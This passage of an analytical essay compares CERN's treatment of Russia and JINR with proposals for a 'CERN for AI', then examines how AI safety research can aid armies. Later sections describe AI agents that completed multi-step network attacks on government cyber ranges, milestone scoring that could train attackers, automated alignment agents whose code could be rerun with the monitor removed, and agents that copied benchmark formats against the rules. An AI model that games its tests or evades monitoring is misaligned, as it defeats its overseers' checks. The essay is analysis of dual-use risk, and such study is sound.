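The evidence of joint research is thinner. JINR's published plans listed the town's missile factory as a participant in its computing project in 2012, and Raduga in 2016. For 2026, Hryn'ova cites only the university, a satellite communications centre and the local special economic zone, which has some 170 firms, many of them under sanctions. In 2014 JINR reported testing electronics for a physics experiment on Raduga's test stands, with a military representative supervising, but in that case the missile designers were helping the physicists. Recent projects include a hydrogen-powered drone and a neutron method for finding hidden defects in rocket engines.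 Hryn'ova describes the military uses of such work as potential and does not trace any technology from CERN to a weapon.

She also found that at least 80 of JINR's 212 Russian partners were under sanctions. Ukraine had sanctioned 71 of them and the European Union 20, so the total depends heavily on sanctions imposed by one party to the war. The charge that JINR works in occupied territory is easier to document. It has projects with institutes in occupied Donetsk and Crimea, and it holds events at a resort it owns near Alushta, which it has presented as being in Russia. These activities may help to legitimise the occupation, but they are unrelated to weapons, so an exclusion of military work would not prevent them.

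Grynyov, who represented Ukraine at JINR for more than two decades, told The Times in June 2024 that the institute gave Moscow "a backdoor" through which spies could reach the latest science. He writes in his own article that JINR has joint ventures with the FSB, Russia's security service, and that JINR's security officers are FSB employees. Hryn'ova identifies one such venture, a company founded in 2008 that makes detectors for explosives and narcotics. Grynyov does not give an example of a JINR physicist who spied at CERN.

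Ukraine had not yet sanctioned JINR when the Council voted in 2024, and Grynyov was still urging it to do so after the Russians had left Geneva. Ukraine imposed the sanctions on 8 August 2025. According to *Ukraine imposes sanctions on 46 people and 305 companies, including Serbia’s NIS* (2025), that day's decrees contained two packages, one against the Russian nuclear corporation Rosatom and the other to align Ukraine's sanctions with those of the United States. The listing made Ukraine's position consistent, but as a government decision it adds no new evidence about what JINR does.

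### The case for keeping contact

CERN's spokesman, Arnaud Marsollier, justified the exception by citing JINR's international status, which he compared to CERN's. Each member state has one representative on JINR's governing committee. A Russian physicist who spoke to The Insider likened the institute to the Red Cross.

In practice JINR has become more Russian since it was founded. Russia paid over 80% of the budget in 2023, whereas the Soviet share was at first less than half. Russians make up 93% of its roughly 5,000 staff. The second-largest national group, from Kazakhstan, has 84 people, according to Qazinform's *Kazakhstan strengthens cooperation with Joint Institute for Nuclear Research*. The other members can vote, but they could not keep the institute running if Russia withdrew, and they would find it hard to refuse a request from the Russian government.

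A week before the Council's vote in June 2024, President Putin chaired a meeting on science at JINR. Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, attended, and Putin afterwards spoke of the importance of science and industry to national security. JINR's Scientific Council presented the visit as support from the host state for NICA, the institute's new collider. It also welcomed CERN's decision and expected the cooperation to go on "despite the geopolitical complications". JINR did not respond to Swissinfo's enquiries about military research. CERN replied that it does only peaceful research, including in its collaborations, and that relations with JINR are now symbolic. This reply does not address Grynyov's charge, which concerns what JINR's staff do at home.

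Many physicists defend the contact without endorsing JINR itself. Hannes Jung, a German particle physicist who works on an experiment at CERN and helped set up the Science4Peace Forum in 2022, values the agreement as a channel that the two sides can use after the war. Alexander Glazov, who comes from Dubna and works in Hamburg, worries about students. He told Physics Today that if they cannot work at CERN, they may turn to China or put their skills to military use.

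Remarks by Mikhail Kovalchuk, who runs the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow and has influence with Putin on science, give Glazov's fear some support. Kovalchuk said in March 2024 that getting Russia's physicists back from CERN was "basically a gift". He has forbidden staff at the institutes under him to join JINR as a way of staying at CERN, so part of the isolation is now Russian policy. Hryn'ova would reply that a physicist who learns at CERN and goes home to teach in Dubna also adds to the supply of skilled people for arms makers. Both sides therefore assume that CERN's main military value lies in the people it trains. They disagree about whether a young Russian physicist is more useful to the army with access to CERN or without it, and neither has data on where such physicists later work.

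### Why the exchange survived 1968

CERN's experiment at Serpukhov went ahead despite the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. Gerson Sher, who spent half a century promoting American scientific cooperation with the Soviet Union and its successors, attributes the different response in 2022 to the fighting. He told Physics Today that the Cold War was cold, while Ukraine is "a hot war". The Czechoslovak army did not resist, so the invasion was over within days, whereas the war in Ukraine was still going on each time the CERN Council met. But fighting alone cannot explain the difference, because Soviet troops had been at war in Afghanistan for more than three years when CERN extended its exchanges in 1983.

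Ukraine was also closer to CERN than either country had been. Czechoslovakia did not belong to CERN in 1968, so nobody on the Council spoke for it. In 2022 the Council's president telephoned Grynyov before the first emergency session, and Ukrainian physicists working on the experiments could object whenever someone proposed to continue as before.

CERN also had more to lose in 1968 than in 2022. Its physicists needed Serpukhov's accelerator then, but by 2022 the leading machine was in Geneva and the Russians needed access to it. Russia's contributions were useful, but CERN spends more than a billion francs a year and could replace them.

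Lastly, the member governments responded differently in the two periods. After 1968, Western Europe soon went back to improving relations with Moscow. After 2022, most of CERN's members imposed sanctions on Russia, and many sent weapons to Ukraine. CERN followed their lead, as it had in the Cold War. The Dubna agreement suggests that the members' interests mattered a lot, because in response to the same war they ended the agreement with Russia but let the one with JINR continue. More of them had a stake in JINR, and letting that agreement continue required no vote.

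## What people mean by a CERN for AI

People use the name "CERN for AI" for plans that have little in common beyond public money and the involvement of several countries. Some plans are to build the most capable AI in the world, while others are only to study how to make companies' models safe. One project that already exists gives scientists time on supercomputers. Brundage, who has published one of the more detailed plans, is unsure whether to keep using the term because it doesn't specify the goal, the members or the legal form.

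Article II.1 of CERN's convention offers a way to compare proposals for a CERN for AI. It limits CERN to fundamental research and closely related work, excludes military work and requires CERN to publish its results. A laboratory shared by rival states on CERN's terms would follow all three rules and also give the rivals some way to take part.

### Safety research and frontier models

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four kinds of body that governments might set up. One of them, the AI Safety Project, is modelled on CERN and on ITER, the fusion reactor that China, the EU, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States are building together in France. It would bring together leading researchers and give them computers and engineers so they could work out how to build and release AI systems that are reliable and hard to misuse.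 Like CERN, it would pool money and talent, but it would study models that companies agreed to share with it, whereas CERN built its own accelerators.

Ho and colleagues also propose a Frontier AI Collaborative, which would buy or develop advanced AI and supply it to countries that the market serves badly. It is modelled on Gavi, an alliance that funds vaccines for poor countries, and the Atomic Development Authority, an international body that the United States proposed after the Second World War to own nuclear technology. People sometimes call such a body a CERN for AI, although distributing a technology is different from doing research.

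The most radical plan, also from 2023, is the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, proposed by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis. It would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would enforce a moratorium on advanced AI development by anyone else, but narrow AI systems, built for particular tasks, would remain legal. The three did not address whether governments would agree to this. Like CERN, MAGIC would be jointly owned by states, but CERN has never had a monopoly. Serpukhov and Fermilab both built more energetic accelerators than CERN had at the time, and CERN could not have stopped them.

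Brundage wrote his plan in late 2024, after leaving OpenAI. Companies and governments would first design chips and data centres that are very hard to steal from or tamper with. They would then pool their safety research and agree on how much risk to accept. After that, they would combine their computing power to take AI "well beyond human levels of intelligence", and finally distribute the benefits, partly as weaker versions of the system. The safety work comes early because it prepares for the capability work, so the plan doesn't restrict the subject of research as CERN does.

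The European version comes from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a laboratory to pioneer the science of trustworthy general-purpose AI and speed up useful applications. The laboratory would work on the foundations of AI, large models, hardware, and applications such as cyber defence and electricity grids. At least 25% of its computing and staff budget would go to foundational research. That research would need a guaranteed minimum to protect it from more immediately useful work, whereas CERN's convention makes fundamental research the purpose of the whole organisation.

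Demis Hassabis has called for a "CERN for AGI" as one of three bodies. In interviews in early 2025, he paired it with a body like the IAEA to watch for unsafe projects and a sort of technical United Nations to decide how people use the systems. He described an aim and a division of labour, but left open who could join, what the laboratory would keep secret and whether it could do military work.

### Which countries could join

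A plan could follow CERN's example and still exclude rival countries from membership, provided it admitted their scientists through exchange agreements. Most of the proposals consider only membership.

MAGIC would depend on the rivals joining more than the other proposals would, because a moratorium without the United States or China would leave many leading developers free to carry on. Brundage also hopes that every country will eventually join. He would begin with the United States, its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand), the EU, and countries that the chip industry depends on, such as Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. He argues that including China could not be delayed for long, given its strength in AI and Taiwan's role in making chips.

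Brundage suggests that participants overcome distrust by raising their commitments in turn. One company might commit 1% of its computing power, another would match it, the first would go to 3%, and so on, so that nobody takes a large risk in a single step. Commitments could also become binding only once enough others have signed. CERN's dealings with Soviet laboratories grew in a similar way, from three visitors in 1960 to a shipment of equipment in 1968. But those visitors came to a laboratory with neutral and socialist members. China would have good reason to distrust a laboratory that started among American allies and brought in an intelligence alliance to help with security.

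Ho and colleagues expect the United States, Britain, AI companies and civil society groups to start the Safety Project. They want membership to broaden later so that developers everywhere recognise the project's findings, but they also suggest restricting it to prevent participants from copying the models. These aims conflict most over China, which has strong AI developers and could make good use of a copied model.

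CFG's plan would exclude rival powers from membership. The founding members would be the EU states, the other countries of the European Economic Area, Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Countries that joined later could become full members, with votes and access to sensitive work, or partial members with neither. Full members would have to meet stricter standards on democracy, human rights and the rule of law, and one of CFG's stated concerns is keeping sensitive technology from geopolitical competitors. Votes would depend partly on how much a country paid, whereas each state has one vote in CERN's Council. Universities and businesses in non-member countries could still join particular programmes under strict security rules. This is the closest any of these plans comes to an exchange agreement, though CFG does not present it as a way to work with a rival.

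### Military work

Brundage's definition of a CERN for AI excludes military work, but he calls this one of the points he is most unsure about. He considers keeping the laboratory civilian and negotiating separate arms control agreements for less advanced military AI. He also considers letting the laboratory develop defensive military technology, which it might then share widely so that no country gains an advantage in attack.

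Even the civilian version would have close ties to security agencies. He suggests that America's National Security Agency might regularly test the project's defences, and that the project might supply intelligence services with technology to help them find secret rival projects. He acknowledges the danger that the security state might take control of the laboratory, or appear to. An organisation that equips intelligence services would struggle to meet CERN's requirement of having "no concern with" military work, especially since the National Security Agency is part of the American defence department.

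The Frontier AI Collaborative might give countries access to its technology in return for restricting their own military AI, and Ho and colleagues say it may be necessary to keep out states likely to use AI in non-peaceful ways. CERN's rule places no such restrictions on its members. A strict rule against members' own military AI would exclude the United States and China, which both have military AI programmes. The Safety Project would not need such a rule to be useful, and Ho and colleagues do not propose one for it.

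CFG relies on secrecy to manage military risks. The upper security tier of its laboratory could house what CFG calls defensive programmes, including automated cybersecurity and intelligence gathering. Petropoulos and colleagues acknowledge that advances in AI cybersecurity could also help attackers, and would assign such work to in-house teams with very limited outside collaboration. They take much of the laboratory's research structure from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, because it gives programme directors unusual freedom to choose partners and back risky ideas. A civilian body can copy that structure, as Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has. But gathering intelligence for governments is hard to separate from work for military requirements, and CERN could not do it.

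### Publication and model weights

The plans differ from CERN most clearly on publication, partly because publishing an AI model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, gives away the technology itself. CERN can publish its measurement of a cross-section without giving readers an accelerator, but an AI model consists largely of its weights, and anyone who has them and enough computers can run it.

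Brundage would therefore keep the weights of the best models secret while telling the public as much as possible about how the project makes decisions. He also wants to test what he calls segmentation, in which staff know only some of the methods for training and running the models, so that a single leaker or defector could not help an outside project much. The collaboration would take in insights from around the world but release only some of them. CERN, by contrast, has a duty to publish. Brundage admits that too much segmentation might make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project.

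CFG would be open by default but would restrict access to its most capable models. It would publish the weights of most early models. If a model was too risky for that, selected firms could license the weights. Customers could use the most dangerous models only by sending questions to CFG's own computers. Staff who hid information without a clear security reason could have their programme closed.

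The two plans also call for different levels of security. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, has published a scale of five levels. Level 3 can probably stop criminal gangs and insiders, level 4 can probably stop most routine operations by the leading state hackers, and level 5 can perhaps stop even most of their top-priority operations, which might cost a billion dollars. CFG wants levels 3 and 4 for its upper tier at first, while Brundage wants level 5 before the collaboration pools its capability work. CFG's measures include occasional tests of employees' integrity and a programme to detect insider threats. Under such rules, a visiting scientist from a rival state would be a security risk, a problem that CERN did not have with its visitors from Dubna.

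Ho and colleagues propose that the Safety Project publish its safety findings for international use. Members could jointly own its commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply, and the proposal cites CERN's practice as an example. The Project could protect companies' models by dividing up information and controlling access, but other scientists would still have to be able to check the results.

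| Proposal | Main work | Members | Military work | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Project | Safety research on companies' models | US, UK, companies and civil society first, others later | No rule proposed | Safety findings public, some inventions licensed |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Obtains or builds advanced AI and distributes it | Broad, perhaps excluding states with non-peaceful aims | Access could reward limits on members' military AI | Restricted for dangerous models |
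| MAGIC | Sole developer of advanced AI | States that sign the moratorium | Moratorium would in principle cover armies | Highly secure |
| Brundage's global project | Security, safety, then AI beyond human level | US and partners first, eventually all | Excluded by definition, but he has doubts | Weights and some methods secret |
| CFG's European laboratory | Trustworthy AI, applications and hardware | EU, EEA, UK, Switzerland and Canada | Defensive and intelligence programmes | Open by default, with a secret tier |

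None of these plans follows all three rules of Article II.1, whether or not it includes rivals. Brundage's plan is closest to CERN on military work and eventual membership but furthest from its limit on subject matter. The Safety Project could satisfy the article with fairly small changes. It would have to exclude military work, limit itself to research it could publish in full, and treat safety engineering as "essentially related" to fundamental science.

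### What Europe has built

In July 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, proposed a European AI Research Council to "pool all of our resources, similar to the approach taken with CERN". CFG envisaged a large central laboratory costing about €31.5 billion over three years. About 200,000 of Nvidia's most advanced processors would cost €13 billion, the equipment to connect them €5 billion, and buildings, cooling and power machinery €6.5 billion. Staff would cost €4.5 billion, assuming 3,000 people at an average of €500,000 a year. Energy and other operating costs made up the rest. CFG intended the laboratory to match the leading companies' computing power in 2026, but that would now cost far more than it budgeted.

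The Commission chose to expand computing capacity. At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, von der Leyen announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, including a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The Commission called this partnership with industry "akin to a CERN for AI". Like CERN, a gigafactory lets many users share equipment that few could afford alone. But its users can be companies with products to sell, and it has no common research programme comparable to CERN's. In early 2026 the EU changed the rules of EuroHPC, its joint body for supercomputers, to allow for gigafactories.

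EuroHPC is a Joint Undertaking, a form of public-private partnership under EU law. Petropoulos and colleagues recommend the same form for their laboratory. They reject a treaty like CERN's because it would take too long, whereas EuroHPC was operating ten months after the Commission proposed it. But a Joint Undertaking offers a weaker guarantee that its rules will last. Any CERN member can block a change to the convention, including the military exclusion, while the EU can amend the regulation behind a Joint Undertaking without every member's consent.

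The research side of von der Leyen's plan became the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), a virtual institute that helps scientists obtain computing power, data and funding. The Commission launched it as a pilot in November 2025 with an initial budget of €107 million, about a three-hundredth of what CFG had asked for. An earlier Science|Business headline read *The European Commission is playing with words*.

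Yet RAISE comes closer to Article II.1 than the grander plans do. Its money comes from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. The programme's 2021 regulation requires the research it covers to focus exclusively on civil applications. Horizon Europe also requires open access to the scientific papers it funds, although recipients may hold back a result to patent it. These conditions come with the funding and could change, because the EU writes a new regulation for each seven-year programme. RAISE also does not bring rivals together, since neither the United States nor China belongs to Horizon Europe, and it has no machine that their laboratories would need to use.

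At Davos in January 2024, Switzerland's foreign ministry launched the International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN) with Swiss universities and other partners from Europe and Africa. ICAIN gives researchers who lack computing power access to existing supercomputers in Switzerland and Finland for projects that benefit the public. Like CERN, it aims to open expensive equipment to people who could not buy it, but it has no treaty among member states and no large machine of its own. Its founding partners did not include institutions from the United States, China or Russia.

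Nobody has built the larger schemes. Several companies still compete at the frontier, so there is no MAGIC. Parts of the system that Ho and colleagues described exist in other forms. National AI safety institutes have worked together in an international network since November 2024, but each still answers to its own government, and China's is not a member. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025, which resembles another of the four bodies they proposed, a commission to build expert consensus. Brundage's plan included ways for sceptical outsiders to check AI systems without weakening their security, and in January 2026 he launched an institute to promote independent audits of AI companies.

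### Objections to a shared laboratory

CERN could attract physicists from many countries because no company owned a proton synchrotron. In AI, companies own the largest machines and the best models. CFG counted some 32,000 specialised chips in EuroHPC's eight supercomputers in 2024, when Microsoft reportedly aimed to have 1.8 million by the end of the year. Chatham House points out that a public safety laboratory would probably not control the most capable systems, so it would depend on companies for information about their data and design that they prefer to keep private.

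Some research can get around this. Ho and colleagues say scientists can develop tests of dangerous capabilities by sending a model questions through an ordinary software connection. Interpretability research requires a model's weights, but not always those of the newest and most sensitive model. Brundage suggests that outside scientists could study the best models on site or through specially designed connections. Computing capacity is also quicker to add than an accelerator is to build. Chatham House notes that more than 10,000 scientists and engineers helped design and build the Large Hadron Collider over a decade, whereas an AI laboratory can install standard chips and servers in stages. These options make a modest safety laboratory plausible, but it would have to work on the companies' terms. To set its own terms, it would need a frontier model and a larger budget than CFG proposed.

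A laboratory with that much computing power might also speed up the development of more dangerous AI. Brundage expects progress to accelerate once his collaboration combines its computers and its secrets, and calls this the most dangerous step of the plan. He answers that a single project far ahead of its rivals could slow down to deal with a safety problem without losing its lead, while companies in a close race could not. But that works only if the lead is large and the outsiders stay weak. CFG's laboratory would not provide such a pause, since it would add a European competitor to a race that Brundage wants to end.

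A laboratory confined to safety avoids most of this problem, but Ho and colleagues worry that it would draw safety researchers away from the companies, where they can see how engineers build new models and raise the alarm internally. Ho and two co-authors worked at Google DeepMind, which had an interest in keeping such people, but Chatham House raises the same concern. Ho and colleagues suggest joint appointments as one remedy. CERN's experience supports this, because most of the physicists who use its machines work for universities and institutes elsewhere. The laboratory might also attract people who would not otherwise work on safety. As a reason not to leave safety research to companies, CFG claims that OpenAI failed to give its safety team the computing power it had publicly promised.

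Other critics doubt that research is AI safety's greatest need. Chatham House notes that CERN has concentrated on fundamental science and has not developed technical standards or benchmarks. AI safety also involves values and social effects, and some risks appear only in particular uses of a system. Chatham House lists tests and auditing tools that regulators could adopt among a laboratory's possible benefits, but somebody else would have to decide what score a model must reach before its release.

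Somebody would also have to enforce that decision, which is why some critics would rather copy the IAEA. A careless developer can ignore a published safety method, and may save money by doing so. Ho and colleagues assign standards and monitoring to a separate organisation, which could do anything from collecting companies' own reports to inspecting large data centres. They expect adequate monitoring to be very difficult between hostile powers. The objection is strong against proposals for a laboratory alone, but it does not apply to Hassabis, who wants both a laboratory and a monitoring body. MAGIC would depend on enforcement from its first day, and CERN has no experience of that because it never had to stop anybody from building an accelerator.

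A final complaint is that advocates idealise CERN's origins. Chatham House, for example, presents it as a symbol of the hope that research could unite countries after the war. The founders did share that hope, but, as Krige argues, American interests and distrust of Germany also shaped the laboratory. An advocate can accept this and conclude that a CERN for AI should likewise serve its members' interests. Brundage does so when he lists what countries might gain, including access to advanced AI, influence over the project and lower military spending.

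Chatham House also thinks founding an international body is harder now than just after the Second World War, because most leading AI companies are in the United States and China, which are arguably in a new cold war. CERN was also a product of the Cold War, but its founders did not have to bring the two main rivals into one organisation.

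## How AI safety research can serve military ends

A shared laboratory could do only AI safety research, under a clause copied from CERN's convention, and still help its members' armies. CERN's clause depends on the purpose of the work, but research meant only to make models safe may produce something a weapons designer wants. Rivals negotiating a treaty therefore also have to consider who could use the work afterwards.

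Research on AI is *separable* if its results, tools and staff give weapons programmes little help beyond what they could get elsewhere, no matter who receives the work. A paper that repeats what every developer knows gives no such help. Separability has to be judged by the most worrying likely recipient, because a laboratory that publishes cannot choose its readers. The definition includes tools and staff because particle physics helped weapons programmes mainly through its equipment and trained people.

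AI safety work can help a weapons programme in four ways. It can make a model more useful for almost any task, or make a system reliable enough for soldiers to trust. A test for a dangerous ability can help someone train a model to have it. A laboratory can also use the models, computers and researchers it gathers for safety work on military projects.

### Human feedback

A newly trained language model only continues text. If somebody asks it for a summary, it may reply with more requests for summaries, because its training text included lists of such requests. Training on human feedback corrects this. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns from their choices to predict which answer they would prefer. Developers then adjust the first model until its answers score well with the second. Safety researchers helped develop the method because what people want is very hard to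 write in code.

The method also made models much more useful. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. OpenAI used the method in ChatGPT later that year. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* gives human feedback as its example of safety work with "capability externalities", meaning that the same change improves both safety and performance.

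Training a model on human feedback teaches it little new chemistry or programming, but makes what it already knows much easier to use. This is valuable to an army, where an officer may need a model to summarise 40 pages of intercepted messages by noon, in the format he asks for. Developers also use human feedback to train models to refuse dangerous requests, but an army that has a model's weights can remove the refusals with further training and still have a model that follows instructions.

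Sharing the basic method of training with human feedback would reveal nothing new now, because all the leading developers know it. But the case shows that a method's military uses can be hard to foresee. In 2017 the best-known experiments with human feedback involved simulated robots and video games, and a committee deciding then whether rival states could share the method would probably have approved it.

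### Robustness on the battlefield

In 2014 three researchers at Google changed every pixel in a photograph of a panda by an amount too small for a person to notice. An image classifier then identified the panda as a gibbon, with 99% confidence. Research on resisting such attacks is a standard part of AI safety, since a driverless car should not misread a stop sign because of a few stickers. An army needs the same resistance in a drone that must tell a tank from a bus, because its enemy will try to fool the drone.

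In January 2025 the Pentagon's DARPA announced a programme called Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness, or SABER, to build an exemplary "red team", a group that attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses. The call for proposals, DARPA's *HR001125S0009 SABER*, covers autonomous ground and air systems that, according to ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Announces Securing AI for Battlefield Effective Robustness Program*, the armed forces could field within one to three years. DARPA quotes the programme's manager, Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, as saying that soldiers deserve to know that their AI is "secure and resilient to adversarial threats". In his slides for prospective bidders, he said that the operational security risks of such systems "are unknown" (DARPA 2025).

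SABER draws openly on civilian research. In a video transcribed in Tech Briefs' *Meet SABER*, DARPA says it wants to take successes from the academic study of attacks on AI into "the operational environment". DARPA's *Future Program* (2025), the notice that announced SABER, cites the panda paper. The citation does not prove that the paper improved any weapon. SABER tests systems rather than building them, but developers can use the results to fix weaknesses. DARPA also wants the red team to have "counter-AI techniques", and learning to fool American drones teaches the team a good deal about fooling other countries' drones.

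DARPA has a longer record in formal methods, which use mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification. The computer scientist Kathleen Fisher (2025) reported in a keynote that skilled red teams could not break into a platform hardened under an earlier programme, High Assurance Cyber Military Systems. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* lists formal verification among the methods that rivals might develop together, although it describes current methods as inadequate for language models. If researchers overcame that limit, armies could use the new methods in their own systems.

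Making an image classifier more robust can make it more useful to an army without raising its ordinary test scores. It may even do slightly worse on unaltered photographs, but a commander who would not have used the earlier version may be willing to use it.

Governments are sometimes willing to make an adversary's weapons more reliable. In the early 1960s, the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations, with the Soviet Union. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* attributes this to a shared interest in preventing accidents and to designs simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. So a government may reasonably share safety research even when it cannot be separated from military uses. Sharing work on robust target classifiers is harder to justify than sharing permissive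 action links, however, because a classifier that no longer mistakes buses for tanks may also be harder to fool with camouflage.

### Tests as training material

Evaluators need to see a model's full capabilities, so *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises them to make the improvements a determined user could foreseeably make, such as adding software tools or training the model further on specialist material. During testing, evaluators may therefore have a more dangerous system than the one the developer gave them.

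*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) describes four ways such evaluations can spread the danger. Published results can encourage a government to start a weapons programme by showing what is possible. Other people can train models on the test data, or copy the techniques that brought out a hidden ability. Evaluators may also train a model to be dangerous in order to study it, which the paper compares in some cases to gain-of-function research in virology.

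*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) counts some research on testing for dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, but warns that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. In practice, it is hard to cooperate on testing without sharing these methods. A test that does not bring out a model's full ability can pass a dangerous model as safe, so better elicitation is much of what evaluators want to learn from one another.

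Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has built an unusually demanding cyber range called "The Last Ones", a simulated company network for a model to attack. A complete attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that it would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in three of ten attempts. It finished 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

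By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the range in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete AISI's second range, in three of ten attempts. Neither range has active defenders, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms, so the results apply to small, poorly defended networks where the attacker already has a way in.

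AISI built the ranges to measure models, but the scoring that makes The Last Ones informative would also suit training. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the range's 32 steps form nine milestones and that a model gets credit for each one it reaches. Developers often train models by trial and error, rewarding the attempts that score well. If only complete attacks earned a reward, a model as good as Opus 4.6 would have learned nothing. With credit for each milestone, it could learn from every attempt that got further than the last.

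A more realistic cyber range would be a better safety test, but also better training for an attacker. AISI plans to add active defences because ranges without them will soon be so easy that they can't distinguish the best models from one another. A model trained on the harder ranges could also learn to get past defenders, though defenders could practise on them too.

A leaked test would be most useful to somebody with a capable model to train, and anyone can obtain an open-weight model because its developers publish the weights. In July 2026 AISI reported that open-weight models were closer to the frontier in cyber tasks than in 2025, when they lagged by six to ten months. It could not predict whether they would match the latest jump at the frontier.

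Publishing only the scores would reveal much less, because nobody can learn how to break into a network from a score of three out of ten. But even AISI's summaries contain a finding useful to an attacker. Models kept improving as AISI let them process more text, up to its limit of 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

### Automated researchers

Frontier models, computing power and skilled staff can serve almost any purpose. Anthropic's experiments with automated alignment researchers are an example. These AI agents, which carry out long tasks largely on their own, look for training methods that correct a model's bad behaviour. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) applied them to ten problems, including deception and sycophancy (the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong).

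For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and a leaderboard of results so far, chose a method and wrote a short paper describing it. After a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained a small open-weight model on a single Nvidia H200 chip for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the result on several safety benchmarks, and the agents used the scores to choose what to try next.

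The best methods reduced all ten problems, and the gains carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers $150 an hour for up to eight hours each to propose methods. On all seven problems for which people submitted ideas, the agents beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour, so five running for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, excluding the chips, while one person's full eight hours would cost $1,200.

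Little in this set-up is specific to safety apart from the benchmarks and some of the rules. The agents try to raise whatever score the program returns. Chen and colleagues have published their code, so an army with a capable model of its own could replace the safety benchmarks with tests of a weapons-relevant capability and remove the monitor. They also found that agents can turn a test into training material, even though the rules forbid it. Ten of the 1,601 methods they examined used training data that copied a benchmark's format.

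How much a shared laboratory would give an army that it doesn't already have depends on the resource. Even if all 1,601 methods took the full 30 minutes, training them would occupy one chip for less than five weeks, and an army could easily rent that much computing power. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* suggests that shared research software may also add little, because so much already exists. Access to a frontier model is much scarcer. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its safety training. Using about 2,400 training examples, it raised the model's score on a safety audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. To repeat that work, a shared laboratory would need an unfinished frontier model, which it would have to guard from its own members.

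The agents did no better when they started from a human researcher's idea, which suggests that a weapons programme using similar agents might need fewer specialists. Keeping skilled people out of military work would then offer less protection than it did in physics. The few people who can set up and check such agents would matter more, and a safety laboratory would train them.

### Correlating safety with capability

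In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how closely progress in AI safety follows progress in general capability. They used the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They put the benchmarks on a common scale, then weighted them so that the models' total scores differed as much as possible. This total, the capability score, accounted for about 71% of the variation between models. It ranged from −7.56 for a very small Qwen model to 4.85 for a large Mixtral model.

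Ren and colleagues then compared how the models ranked on capability and on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The result is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose five invented models take two safety tests, on which a higher score means a safer model:

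| Model | Capability score | Test X | Test Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 88 | 60 |
| B | 2 | 91 | 75 |
| C | 0 | 70 | 55 |
| D | −2 | 64 | 72 |
| E | −4 | 52 | 66 |

On test X, only A and B change places. The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. A developer could probably raise its score on this test simply by training a more capable model, and then advertise the result as progress in safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing". On test Y, the squared differences add up to 22 and ρ is −0.1, so the test measures something that does not improve with capability.

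Around half of the safety benchmarks studied resembled test X. A benchmark of how well answers match human preferences had a 78.7% correlation with capability, which fits the history of human feedback, and a popular test of truthfulness had an 81.2% correlation. The average for two ordinary capability benchmarks was 67.5%. Three tests of resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, had correlations between −28% and −43%, so more capable models tended to resist slightly less well. Scores for sycophancy also got worse with capability, with a correlation of −66.8%.

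In their result most relevant to weapons, Ren and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to test models for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They counted a model as safer the less it knew, and found correlations between safety and capability of −81% to −88%. More capable models nearly always knew more that could help a weapons programme. A safety method that makes models more capable in general may therefore also increase their dangerous knowledge, though answering such questions is still far from building a weapon.

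These figures describe models from early 2024, such as Llama 3, and the correlations can change. Ren and colleagues suggest that one older robustness test may have measured something distinct from capability in earlier models, but by 2024 its scores correlated closely with capability. They recommend repeating the measurements as training methods change.

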